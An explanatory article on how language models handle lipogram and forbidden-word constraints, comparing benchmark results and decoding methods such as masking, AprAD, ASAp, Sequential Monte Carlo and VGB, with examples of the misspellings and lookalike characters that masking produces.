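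Models score higher on shorter texts. *The OuLiBench Benchmark* (Calderaro, Miaschi and Dell'Orletta, September 2025) tested four larger models and four smaller ones built or adapted for Italian, asking them for Italian sentences under constraints borrowed from Oulipo. The prompts described the rule directly, without the word "lipogram", and put the banned letter in quotation marks.

| Model | Sentences without the banned letter |
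|---|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 89% |
| DeepSeek | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% |
| LLaMAntino-3-ANITA-8B | 59% |
| Velvet-14B | 47% |
| Maestrale | 32% |
| Minerva-7B | 28% |

Under a ban on the letter "e", the ANITA model wrote "Un topo salta sopra un muro alto" ("A mouse jumps over a high wall"), which obeys the ban. Velvet wrote "Il bosco era fitto e misterioso" ("The forest was dense and mysterious"), which breaks it and even includes the word "e", Italian for "and".

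GPT-4o mini's 89% isn't comparable with the 47% average in Vasileva's benchmark, because the tests differ in language, letters and text length. GPT-4o mini scored higher even though it is older and smaller than most of the models Vasileva tested, and much of the difference probably comes from length. A model that gets each sentence right 89% of the time, independently of the others, gets ten in a row right only 31% of the time.

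Adding 15 example sentences to the prompt helped a little, raising ANITA's score from 59% to 64% and Maestrale's from 32% to 34%. Minerva and Velvet copied the examples almost word for word, so Calderaro and colleagues left them out of this comparison. A copied sentence without the banned letter would pass a letter check, but it wouldn't show that the model can write one itself.

Calderaro and colleagues also read the passing sentences for grammar, coherence and appropriate wording, but they don't give scores for these. They also aimed to test whether models can reflect on the constraints and on their own output, but they report no results. Vasileva's revision test comes closest to answering this. Its small gains for the two strongest models could mean that the models don't detect their remaining errors, or that they detect them but can't fix them.

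### Forbidden words, with and without reasoning

A 98% pass rate for a forbidden word means little if the word was unlikely to come up anyway, and Vasileva doesn't report how often models avoid it without being asked. The party game Taboo has a harder version of the rule, because players must describe a target word without using the most obvious related words, which are listed on a card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 194 Italian cards and asked for descriptions of up to 30 words. The prompt also ruled out any word with the same root as a forbidden one. For comparison, the models described the same targets with a prompt that didn't mention the forbidden words.

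| Model | Valid when the prompt omits the forbidden words | Valid when the prompt lists them |
|---|---:|---:|
| gemma-3-4b | 34.0% | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% |

A description also counted as invalid if it contained the target word. The first column shows that these words are hard to avoid by accident, so the instruction works. Even a four-billion-parameter model follows it on nine cards out of ten.

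Reasoning before the answer raised gpt-oss-20b from 72.2% to 97.4%. The share of descriptions containing a forbidden word exactly as it appeared on the card fell from 16.0% to 1.0%. Candussio and colleagues conclude that reasoning actively helps enforce the rule. That is likely, but the two runs differed in other ways. The reasoning run had a budget of 2,048 tokens instead of 80, and only that run used a repetition penalty. Common versions of this penalty also treat the tokens in the prompt as already used. If this one did, it would have directly lowered the probability of the forbidden words, because the prompt lists them.

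People show a similar difference. When players described a word aloud without preparation, 82.1% of their descriptions followed the strict form of the rule, which excludes words with the same root. When they had time to think and wrote their descriptions down, 97.5% did. Each figure comes from about 40 descriptions, so the close match with the model's scores may be a coincidence.

Obeying the rule didn't make the descriptions useful. Human guessers found the target from 23.4% of the descriptions that models wrote when they were only prompted to follow the rule, compared with 85% of humans' written descriptions. Candussio and colleagues think that models instructed this way become too cautious and leave out information.

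When the forbidden words were blocked during generation, guessers found the target 38.1% of the time. In gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, blocking every token that shared a stem with a forbidden word removed all the violations, but 17.5% of the model's descriptions contained the target word itself, up from 3.1% under prompting alone.

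## Blocking the letter during generation

The software that picks each token can enforce a letter ban whether or not the model follows the instruction. The simplest method is masking.

### How masking works

Before generation starts, a program goes through the model's vocabulary and lists every token that contains the banned letter. It then repeats four steps until the text ends:

1. The model gives every token in the vocabulary a score.
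2. The program adds minus infinity to the score of each listed token and zero to the others, which is how *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) writes the mask.
3. The usual conversion of scores into probabilities then gives the listed tokens a probability of zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. The program draws one of the remaining tokens and adds it to the text.

Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.6, "a" 0.3 and "our" 0.1. Under a ban on "e", masking sets "the" to zero and rescales the rest, so "a" rises to 0.75 and "our" to 0.25. The model still runs only once per token, so masking adds little computation. According to *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026), companies widely use masking to make models produce data in valid formats, and OpenAI's programming interface is one example.

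A text contains an "e" only if one of its tokens does, so blocking every token that contains one guarantees that the letter never appears. Dang and colleagues point out that masking can fail with a format like JSON, because the output may reach its length limit with a bracket still open. A letter ban avoids this problem, since any opening stretch of a lipogram is also a lipogram. But as *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) stresses, a mask controls only what the software can emit. It doesn't change the model's underlying probabilities or ensure that the text makes sense.

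Words are harder to block than letters, because a model can assemble a forbidden word from harmless tokens. In their Taboo experiment, Candussio and colleagues blocked every token that formed the start of a forbidden stem or started with one. One card forbade the Italian phrase "per la miseria". Because many other words start with "per" ("for") or "la" ("the"), that card blocked 2,171 tokens, including "permitting" and "larghezza" ("width"). The average card blocked 469 of the vocabulary's 262,145 tokens. Compared with prompting alone, blocking raised the share of valid descriptions to 98.5% for gemma-3-4b but lowered it to 92.3% for gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, mostly because gpt-oss-20b gave away the target word.

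### What a simple list leaves available

Blocking every token that contains "e" still lets the model write "E", unless the program ignores case. The model can also use "é", "è", the Cyrillic letter that looks identical to "e", and any word in a script that has no "e".

Models can get around a blocked letter by using accented letters or another alphabet. When Melcer and colleagues masked the letter "a" in a critique of the Mona Lisa, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 wrote about "The Moná Licá". When they masked "u" in a history of artificial intelligence, the model wrote "computer science" in Russian and Alan Turing's surname in Cyrillic.

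A longer list can close some of these gaps, but it can miss accented letters. Computers usually store "é" as two bytes, so a model with single-byte tokens can build it from two tokens, neither of which contains the letter. The program then has to check how tokens combine. Plain "e" doesn't have this problem because it is a single byte that never forms part of another character.

No list of blocked characters can prevent misspelling. A model can write "villagrs" using pieces such as "v", "gr" and "s", which the program can't block without also blocking ordinary words.

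### An early test with GPT-2

Roush, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *Most Language Models can be Poets too*, applied this kind of filter to GPT-2-medium, a small model even then. They built a dataset called Lipogram-e from the book-length English works without "e" that they knew of. It contains *Gadsby*, *A Void* and most of Christian Bök's *Eunoia*. Each chapter of *Eunoia* uses a single vowel, and they left out the one that uses "e".

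They compared the original model with versions they had trained further on these books for 5 and 20 epochs (passes through the training text). They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words of a test text. A perplexity of 200 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.

| GPT-2-medium | Errors, no filter | Errors, filter | Perplexity, no filter | Perplexity, filter |
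|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 28.2% | 0% | 237.37 | 211.53 |
| 5 epochs | 0.5% | 0% | 78.24 | 77.99 |
| 20 epochs | 0.3% | 0% | 75.58 | 75.10 |

Training on lipograms removed most of the errors, but even 20 epochs didn't remove them all. Roush and colleagues don't say whether the error rate counts tokens, words or passages, so it isn't comparable with the failure rates of later models.

The paper describes the filter as strictly better than training alone, but both of its advantages follow from how it works. It produces no violations because it blocks every word containing an "e". It lowers perplexity because the test text contains no "e", so the filter never blocks the word that comes next, and rescaling can only raise that word's probability. For the original model, perplexity fell from 237.37 to 211.53, a ratio of 0.89, which means that the filter typically left about 89% of the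 probability in place. After training, it left more than 99%. These figures don't measure the quality of what the model writes when it generates freely with the filter on.

Roush and colleagues warned that their filters can cripple a model's ability to write rare words, because the filters treat each token as a whole word although many tokens are pieces of words. Filtered models also produced gibberish, repetition, profanity and computer code, which became more likely as the filter removed more tokens, and more probable ones. They suggested using models with a vocabulary of whole words, such as Transformer-XL, which has 267,735 entries to GPT-2's 50,257. The writing tool they released also lets a person pick each token from the allowed list, and that person would presumably notice a word going wrong.

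### The target distribution and the masked one

The damage comes from a difference between two ways of removing forbidden texts. The first starts from the model's probabilities for whole texts. It discards every text that contains the banned letter and rescales the rest by a single number:

target(x) = P(x) / Z if x is free of the letter, and 0 otherwise

Here P(x) is the model's probability for the text x, and Z is the total probability of all texts without the letter. This formula defines the target distribution, which keeps the relative probabilities of the permitted texts. If one lipogram is ten times as likely as another under the model, it is also ten times as likely under the target.

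Masking instead rescales at every step:

masked(x) = P(x) / (A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ) if x is free of the letter, and 0 otherwise

Masking divides a text's original probability by the product of Aᵢ over all steps, where Aᵢ is the share of probability that the allowed tokens hold at step i. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out that this product differs from text to text. It is smallest for texts in which the model repeatedly gave high probability to tokens containing the banned letter, so masking raises the probability of those texts by the largest factor. For example, suppose two lipograms are equally likely without the mask. If the mask removes half the probability at ten steps of the first and nothing at any step of the second, masking makes the first 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as the second.

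Melcer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that writes two tokens, each either A or B. All four possible texts are equally likely, and the rule forbids AA, so the other three should each have a probability of 1/3. Under masking, the first token is still A half the time, because A alone doesn't break the rule. The mask then blocks a second A, so B must follow, and AB gets a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

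Now suppose that B follows A with a probability of only 0.0001. The model would almost never write AB, so AB has a very low probability under the target. Masking still gives AB a probability of 1/2, because B is the only token left after A.

| Text | Target, equal chances | Masked, equal chances | Target, B rare after A | Masked, B rare after A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.0001 | 1/2 |
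| BA | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.49995 | 1/4 |
| BB | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.49995 | 1/4 |

In the second case, masking makes AB about 5,000 times as likely as it should be. The distortion can grow with the length of the text, even when the model assigns every string the same probability. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Parser Already Knows* with strings of five binary digits, where a string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros. Seventeen strings satisfy the rule, so the model should write 00000 one time in 17, but with masking it does so half the time.

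### How a word breaks

The same thing happens inside words. Suppose that a story has reached "A kind old man had a shop in our", with "e" banned. The probabilities here are invented, and for simplicity only four tokens are possible:

| Next token | Model's probability | After masking |
|---|---:|---:|
| village | 0.70 | 0 |
| street | 0.20 | 0 |
| town | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| vill | 0.04 | 0.40 |

The mask allows "vill", the first token in an unusual split of "village", because it contains no "e". If the sampler picks it, the model then gives "age" a probability of 0.97 and "ages" 0.02, and the mask blocks both. The remaining 0.01 is divided among "ag" (0.006), "a" (0.003) and "ain" (0.001). After rescaling, the story continues with "villag" 60% of the time, "villa" 30% and "villain" 10%. The sampler can't go back and choose "town", so the story gets either a misspelled word or one that the model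 had given a low probability.

If the rest of the story is equally likely to avoid "e" after "town" and after each of the three surviving pieces, the target distribution's weights are 0.06 for "town" and 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004 for "vill". The probability of "vill" is therefore about 0.7% under the target distribution, compared with 40% under masking.

In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) masked any token that would make a word longer than five letters. One text broke off at "a 30-yr fixed mortg..." because the mask allowed the five letters of "mortg" but blocked the rest of "mortgage".

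A stricter mask could allow a token only if the word so far can still be completed as a dictionary word without "e". It would block "villag" but not "vill", so a sentence about an old man's shop in "our village" could still come out as "our villain".

One broken word can also lead to others, because the model bases each new word on the text before it. In Mistral's masked story about the cobbler, a later sentence mentions an old friend "who hd lvd n ths tow n yrs ag". "Had", "in" and "this" contain no "e", so the mask didn't stop the model from spelling them properly. It was probably imitating the dropped letters in its own earlier words.

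Masking doesn't always do this much harm. When Melcer and colleagues blocked "o" in a description of elephants, Mistral wrote mostly ordinary English about "rain-drenched jungles" and "massive, curved tusks". The distortion is small when the model gives little probability to the banned letter, either because the letter is rare or because the model is already following the instruction to avoid it.

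### Estimating what lies ahead

Masking would match the target if the program also weighted each token by the chance that the model, having chosen it, would finish the text within the rule, as in the earlier choice between "last" and "finally". Calculating that chance exactly takes too much computation. Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate it from the candidate token and the state of the parser, the program that tracks where the text stands in a grammar. On database queries and logical formulas, this brought the output four to five times closer to the target than masking, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking.

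They didn't test letter bans, and the method would probably work less well for them. A parser for database queries tracks which brackets are open and what may follow. Under a letter ban, every text without the letter leaves the parser in the same state, so it can't distinguish "vill" from "town", and only the candidate token carries information. Dang and colleagues estimate the chance with a simpler statistical model that imitates the language model. This simpler model could in principle learn that "vill" usually leads to an "e". Other methods replace earlier tokens once a violation occurs.

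### Penalising the letter instead

A program can also discourage a letter without forbidding it. Kaliosis and Pavlopoulos (2025), in *Learning to Align*, developed a method called FADA for reading old manuscripts, where letter frequencies vary from century to century. One version works during generation and needs no retraining. It uses beam search, which keeps several partial texts at once and extends those with the best scores. Each partial text gets the score

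λ × log P(text) − (1 − λ) × W

where W is the distance between the text's letter frequencies and a set of desired frequencies, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. For a lipogram, they set the desired frequency of the banned letter to zero.

They asked Llama 3.1 for short stories on 30 topics, with "a", "e" or "l" banned, and compared the method with ordinary beam search. The prompt explained what a lipogram is.

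| Banned letter | Violation rate, ordinary | Violation rate, FADA | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, FADA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| a | 6.48% | 5.73% | 3.64 | 3.81 |
| e | 10.60% | 8.66% | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| l | 3.02% | 2.50% | 2.24 | 2.03 |

The table doesn't fully support Kaliosis and Pavlopoulos's conclusion that FADA effectively enforces character-level constraints. They define the violation rate as the percentage of outputs that contain the letter. With 30 outputs per letter, that rate could only change in steps of 3.33 points, and none of the six figures fits those steps. The rates without FADA look more like the share of characters that are the banned letter, since "a", "e" and "l" make up about 8%, 12% and 4% of the letters in English text. If the figures measure that share, a 600-letter story would still contain about 50 "e"s with FADA, compared with 64 without it.

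The formula may explain why the effect is so small. Kaliosis and Pavlopoulos define W by sorting both sets of frequencies by size before comparing them, which discards the information about which letter is which. Under this definition, swapping the frequencies of "e" and "t" would not change the penalty. Even if their software compares letter by letter, an "e" frequency of 10.6% instead of zero adds only about 0.02 to W, given 26 letters. At λ = 0.5, and with the other letters equal, a story without "e" would be chosen over one with "e" only if it were at least 98% as likely under the model.

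## Sampling methods that go back and choose other words

Masking breaks words because the program can't change a token once the model has written it. When an error occurs, other methods discard some of the text and let the model choose again. They stay closer to the target distribution, but they run the model more often.

### Starting again from scratch

Rejection sampling is the simplest of these methods. The model writes without a mask, and the program discards any text that contains the banned letter and samples again. The accepted texts follow the target distribution exactly.

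The average number of attempts is 1 divided by the chance of a clean text, so the cost rises steeply with length. For a 5% chance of error per token and 200 tokens, this is

1 / 0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 28,500

The program can stop each attempt at its first error, usually within a few dozen tokens. Even so, producing one clean text takes about 570,000 runs of the model, a generation ratio of about 2,850.

Small models can do much worse than 5%. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, for a one-sentence story without "e". Only 6 of 10,000 samples passed, although each was just 32 tokens long. That implies an error rate of about 21% per token, counting some texts that failed because they ended early. At that rate, a clean text of 200 tokens would take more than 10²⁰ attempts.

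### Remembering what failed

Rejection sampling can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures, or ASAp, avoids this by keeping a record of failures. Melcer and colleagues describe it as a form of sampling without replacement:

1. The model writes a text, one token at a time.
2. If the banned letter appears, the program records the text up to that point.
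3. It subtracts the probability of the recorded text from every step that led to it, and rescales.
4. The model starts again from the beginning with the corrected probabilities.

In the earlier example of two-token texts, AA was forbidden and all four texts were equally likely. Once ASAp has drawn AA, it removes that text's probability of 1/4. The chance of starting with A falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and a text that starts with A must continue with B. On the next draw, AB, BA and BB therefore each have a probability of 1/3, which matches the target distribution.

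ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the probability of forbidden text. Under a letter ban, errors can occur throughout the text, and recording one failed opening doesn't prevent the same forbidden word after a slightly different opening. Melcer and colleagues call such a rule dense and note that ASAp is then about as slow as rejection sampling.

Keeping the record can also take a lot of time and memory. When Özgü and colleagues ran ASAp on a full grammar for database queries, a single sample took about 84 minutes, compared with three to four seconds for their own trained corrector, and ASAp's stored state grew by 7 to 8 megabytes per token.

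*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) also samples exactly, but rules out more failing openings per attempt. Under a letter ban these are easy to find, because at each position the model has already scored every token that contains the letter. This helps only until a new attempt differs from the old one by a word, after which the program has to find the failing openings again.

### Going back part of the way

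Melcer and colleagues' own method, Approximately Aligned Decoding (AprAD), keeps ASAp's record but usually doesn't return to the beginning. It uses a test from speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up a large model in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one determines how many to keep. AprAD treats the failed text as the draft and uses the corrected probabilities to determine how much of it to keep.

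After an error, the program first removes the failed text's probability, as ASAp does. It then goes through the text from the start and keeps each token with probability

new probability / old probability

or always, if the new probability is at least as high. At the first token that fails this test, it discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability has risen, and the model continues from there.

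These ratios combine into a simple formula. Let fₖ be the probability, given the first k tokens, that the model would continue exactly as the failed text did. The chance that at least the first k tokens survive is

(1 − fₖ) / (1 − f₀)

The sampler is therefore likely to remove tokens that made the error almost certain. Suppose a text opens "Last but not least", with "e" banned and each word a single token, and the model assigns these invented probabilities: 0.05 to "Last", 0.5 to "but", 0.98 to "not" and 0.99 to "least".

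| What AprAD keeps | Chance |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 47.2% |
| "Last" | 49.7% |
| "Last but" | 2.0% |
| "Last but not" | 1.0% |

About 97% of the time, the program goes back to a point where the model had a real choice. With "Last but not least", for example, it might keep "Last" and continue with "night". Masking would always keep "Last but not" and replace only "least", while ASAp would always start again from the beginning.

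Melcer and colleagues show that all three methods are versions of one algorithm and differ only in how far they back up after an error. They suggest that making this distance adjustable could produce methods in between, where backing up further would be slower but match the target more closely.

AprAD doesn't reach the target exactly, because it applies the test only after an error. A text that happens to avoid the forbidden continuation never faces the test and stays somewhat too likely. The two-token example shows how much distortion remains. The table gives the probability of AB when AA is forbidden:

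| Case | Target | Masking | AprAD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All texts equally likely | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.417 |
| B follows A one time in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.00015 |

AprAD removes half of masking's distortion in the first case and nearly all of it in the second, the one that resembles a broken word like "villag".

Melcer and colleagues measured the same trade-off in a larger simulation. Their artificial model generated three tokens, each A, B or C with equal probability. They drew 10,000 texts by each method and measured the difference from the target distribution as KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match.

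| Forbidden texts | Method | Divergence | Generation ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AAA and AAC | Masking | 0.0429 | 1.000 |
| | AprAD | 0.0157 | 1.013 |
| | ASAp | 0.0012 | 1.041 |
| All except AAA, AAB, ABA and BAA | Masking | 0.1771 | 1.670 |
| | AprAD | 0.0521 | 2.142 |
| | ASAp | 0.0000 | 3.644 |

Masking's ratio rises above 1 in the stricter case because sometimes all three tokens are forbidden and the program has to back up. ASAp needs little more computation than AprAD here because there are only 27 possible texts, so it soon finds most of the errors.

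### The lipogram experiment

The test on real text used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Melcer and colleagues gave it five tasks: write a story, describe elephants, explain how to tie a tie, critique the Mona Lisa and summarise the history of artificial intelligence. They combined each task with a ban on each of the five vowels, which made 25 prompts. For each prompt, they generated one response under each of four conditions (masking, AprAD, ASAp and no enforcement). The prompt stated the ban in every condition.

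Each response could be up to 200 tokens long. If a method reached 2,000 runs of the model first, the program stopped and returned the text as it stood before the latest error. The software sampled from the 20 most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.8, which moderately favours the more likely ones.

Human raters scored the quality of each response from 1 to 5, regardless of whether it obeyed the ban. They also rated whether it followed the intent of the rule, with 3 meaning yes, 2 ambiguous and 1 no. Any response that contained the banned letter automatically received a 1 for intent. The table gives averages and standard deviations.

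| Method | Quality (1–5) | Intent rating (1–3) | Generation ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Masking | 3.56 ± 1.69 | 2.32 ± 0.90 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| AprAD | 4.52 ± 1.16 | 2.84 ± 0.55 | 4.20 ± 4.53 |
| ASAp | 1.72 ± 1.17 | 2.36 ± 0.81 | 321 ± 397 |
| No enforcement | 4.68 ± 0.85 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

Without enforcement, the model used the banned vowel in all 25 responses. With AprAD it never did, and its quality score was only 0.16 points lower, a difference too small to be meaningful with 25 responses per method. AprAD scored higher than masking by 0.96 points for quality and 0.52 for intent. Both differences are a little over twice their standard errors if the ratings are independent, so they are probably real, but their sizes are uncertain.

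Each method had 25 whole-number ratings for intent, so only one set of counts fits each average and standard deviation. Under masking, raters judged that 15 responses followed the intent, 3 were ambiguous and 7 did not follow it. For AprAD, the counts were 23, 0 and 2. Masking produced an acceptable lipogram more often than not, and AprAD still produced some workarounds. For example, its critique of the Mona Lisa, written without "a", renames the painter "Leonymus Léonifor de Vinci".

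AprAD ran the model an average of about four times per finished token. The standard deviation is larger than the average, so some responses must have needed many more runs per token.

### Why ASAp's scores mislead

ASAp scored only 1.72 for quality, mostly because of the limit of 2,000 runs. Most of its published outputs are fragments like "To create", "The Mon" or "1". ASAp restarts after every error, so the program returned whatever the current attempt had produced when it hit the limit. With a 5% error rate, 2,000 runs would allow only about 100 failed attempts, far fewer than the 28,500 that rejection sampling needs on average.

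The limit also explains the generation ratio. If the program stops after 2,000 runs with a two-token fragment, the ratio is 1,000, so the average of 321 depends heavily on the length of the fragments. It doesn't measure how much computation a finished ASAp lipogram would take, which could be far more.

Very short outputs make the intent rating unreliable. Several raters treated them as violating the intent, which lowered the score. But a fragment like "The Mon" has hardly any room for a misspelling or a foreign word, so other fragments may have scored well just because they were short. The experiment shows that ASAp is impractical for this task at this budget, but it can't show how good ASAp's completed texts would be. In principle, they should match the target more closely than AprAD's.

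ASAp did much better where errors were rarer. Melcer and colleagues also had StarCoder2-15B write Python programs under a rule against calling functions that don't exist. On the 233 tasks where the methods produced different code, ASAp's programs passed the tests 26.1% of the time and AprAD's 25.9%, compared with 22.1% for masking and 21.4% without enforcement. ASAp's generation ratio was only 1.56, and AprAD's was 1.08.

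### What one small model can show

The experiment is good evidence that AprAD can get better lipograms than masking from a model that can't follow the rule by itself. It is weak evidence about other models, because the one tested, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, dates from 2023 and has only seven billion parameters. All the banned letters were vowels, and the results combine "e" with "u", which is far less common than "e".

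These methods help less when a model already follows the rule well. If it breaks the ban at one token in a thousand, about 82% of its 200-token texts have no violations, and rejection sampling needs 1.2 attempts on average. GPT-5.5, which slipped eight times in Vasileva's benchmark, may be close to this rate.

AprAD also needs the model's probabilities at every step. Anyone can run it on an open model like Mistral, but not on a service that returns only text.

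### Keeping several texts at once

Instead of repairing an error afterwards, a program can estimate which partial texts are likely to lead to one. Sequential Monte Carlo, the method that Lew and colleagues applied to language models in 2023, does this by developing many partial texts in parallel. Combined with a mask, it works as follows for a letter ban:

1. The model adds one permitted token to each partial text.
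2. The program multiplies the text's weight by the share of probability that the mask left in place.
3. When a few texts hold most of the weight, the program draws a new set from the old one, in proportion to weight. Heavy texts are copied and light ones usually disappear.

The weights counteract the distortion that masking causes. In the story about the old man's shop, the mask leaves only 1% of the probability after "vill", so the partial text ending there keeps 1% of its weight. The program will probably replace it with a copy of a text that says "town". *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) also aims to sample from the target distribution.

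*GrammarRL* (2026) draws a new set of texts only when the effective number of texts, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread among them, falls below a third of the total. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) calculates a correction without checking the whole vocabulary at each step. This helps when a rule is slow to check, but it helps less with a lipogram because a program can list every token containing "e" in advance.

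The method can choose only among the texts it has. If all of them have reached a fragment like "vill", copying them won't produce "town". Golowich, Chen and colleagues studied how many parallel texts are enough in *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026). Even if the program estimates future success fairly well, the number their upper bound on the error requires for a given accuracy grows with the square of the text's length. They also proved that even with perfect estimates, the standard method needs a number that grows at least with the square root of the length.

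In the experiments on mathematics problems, a closer match to the target didn't always mean better answers, and worse estimates of future success often went with higher accuracy. None of the experiments tested lipograms, but the result is a reason not to treat distance from the target as a measure of a text's quality.

### Calculating the chance of an error

Another approach looks ahead with a simpler model in place of the language model. This is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between a fixed number of hidden states and produces a token from each. According to Melcer and colleagues, it has thousands or tens of thousands of states and learns to imitate the language model's output. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that the hidden Markov model is simple enough to allow an exact calculation of how likely it is to satisfy a rule over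 the rest of a text.

The program expresses the rule as an automaton, a machine that changes state as it reads each token. For a letter ban, the automaton needs only two states, "no banned letter so far" and "banned letter found", and it can never leave the second. The chance C that the next d tokens are all clean, starting from hidden state z, is then

C(d, z) = sum over z′ of T(z, z′) × a(z′) × C(d − 1, z′)

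where T(z, z′) is the probability of moving from z to z′, a(z′) is the share of tokens produced in z′ that lack the letter, and C(0, z) = 1. This is a simplified form of the backward calculation in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025). The program multiplies the language model's probability for each candidate token by this chance.

For example, suppose "town" leads to an ordinary state, in which 80% of tokens are clean at every step. After "vill", only 1% of the next tokens are clean, and then the text returns to the ordinary state. The chance of ten clean tokens is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 after "town" and 0.01 × 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.0013 after "vill". With the earlier probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04, the program would choose "vill" less than 1% of the time.

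The only hard part is imitating English, since the automaton accepts both "vill" and "town". Errors in the estimates can lead to strange words, but they can't let a banned letter through, because a token that contains it always gets zero probability. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) extends the approach to a more flexible kind of automaton, which matters for complicated patterns but adds little for a two-state rule.

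Melcer and colleagues acknowledge impressive results for both kinds of look-ahead, but warn that the estimates tend to become inaccurate when almost any continuation soon leads to an error. The small Qwen model illustrates this problem for estimates based on trial continuations. If only 6 continuations in 10,000 are clean, a hundred trials have a 94% chance of all failing. The program would then estimate a zero chance of success for both a good word and a bad one. Melcer and colleagues didn't include either method in their lipogram experiment.

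*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) applies automata to diffusion models, which predict many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. The method samples exactly from the model's predictions at a given step, but those predictions treat the positions as independent. A letter ban then amounts to masking each position separately, which wouldn't by itself keep the two halves of a word consistent.

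### Deleting one token at a time

Later work has mostly tested code, database queries and other structured text. *AdapTrack* (2025), for example, backtracks while writing code. In its worked example, the program keeps the token "matrix" only about 0.91% of the time and otherwise switches to another token. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) moves repeatedly from one permitted text to another, and *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) develops several texts in parallel to control the grammar that small models write.

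Rohatgi and colleagues did test their method, VGB, on a letter ban. At each step, VGB either adds a token or deletes the last one. It keeps no record of failed texts. Its choice depends on an estimate of how likely a partial text is to finish cleanly, and for the lipogram they used the crudest possible one, which assumes that each remaining token is clean with a fixed probability α. From their formula, the chance of deleting the last token comes to

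α / (α + A)

where A is the share of probability on permitted tokens. With α at 0.1, VGB deletes the last token 10% of the time when A is 0.9. After "vill", where A is 0.01, it does so 91% of the time. The look-ahead is therefore very short, but it is enough to detect a dead end one token after entering it.

They used VGB to draw 1,000 texts of 32 tokens from Qwen2.5-0.5B for each of five values of α from 0.1 to 0.5, and compared them with texts produced by masking. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge which text in each pair was more coherent, and a larger Qwen model to measure how probable the texts were. VGB did better on both measures across a broad range of α. Its advantage in coherence grew as text length increased from 8 to 16 tokens, and was about the same at 32.

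This supports the finding that backing up improves on masking, with a different model and many more samples. But nobody rated the texts for intent, and a text that switches to fluent Spanish might be coherent and still count as a workaround. Rohatgi and colleagues also didn't compare VGB with AprAD, so it isn't clear which gives better lipograms for the same computation.

In theory, VGB reaches the target distribution even with rough estimates, if it runs for long enough. To save time, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped at the first text to reach full length, which they acknowledge can bias the output. VGB generally took more steps than their version of masking, which drew 32 candidate tokens at a time and drew again if all of them contained an "e". But masking took 148,251 steps to produce one 16-token text, because the model had reached a point where almost every likely continuation contained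 the letter.

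## The workarounds, kind by kind

Melcer and colleagues gave their raters four examples of how a response can break the intent of a letter ban: dropping letters excessively, adding unnecessary accents, using lookalike characters, and switching to a foreign language. The responses also contain several other kinds of workaround. The table gives one sample of each, all from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

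| Kind | Sample | Ordinary wording | Banned letter | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped letter | villagrs' | villagers' | e | Masking |
| Replaced letter | unches | inches | i | Masking |
| Punctuation in the letter's place | ov-r | over | e | Masking |
| Accented letter | Moná Licá | Mona Lisa | a | Masking |
| Lookalike character | Marvin, with a Cyrillic "а" | Marvin | a | Masking |
| Another language or script | компьютерная наука | computer science | u | Masking |
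| Invented word | necktube | necktie | i | Masking |
| Invented name | Sir Gavr | any knight's name | e | AprAD |
| Too short to test anything | In this | a full critique | e | ASAp |

Most of these come from masking, which can't replace the start of a word once the model has written it. Melcer and colleagues print the responses to ten randomly chosen prompts, and every masked response has at least one misspelled or invented word. Some of these responses have few other spelling errors. The instructions for tying a tie without "o" contain "anchered" for "anchored", and a description of elephants has "bulbus" for "bulbous". Raters accepted 15 of the 25 masked responses as following the intent of the ban, so they almost certainly accepted some with errors this small.

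### Misspelled words

A reader can easily understand "villagrs'", since only one English word fits, but text gets harder to read as more letters disappear. For comparison with their models, Balasubramanian and colleagues had a simple program delete every "e" from *The Great Gatsby*. The novel then opens "In my youngr and mor vulnrabl yars my fathr gav m som advic". Most of this is readable with effort, but some words become ambiguous. "There" and "three" both become "thr", and "planet" becomes "plant".

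Mistral's masked story about the cobbler also drops letters that nobody banned. It has "wndw" for "window", which has no "e", so the reader has to decode the word even though the full spelling was allowed.

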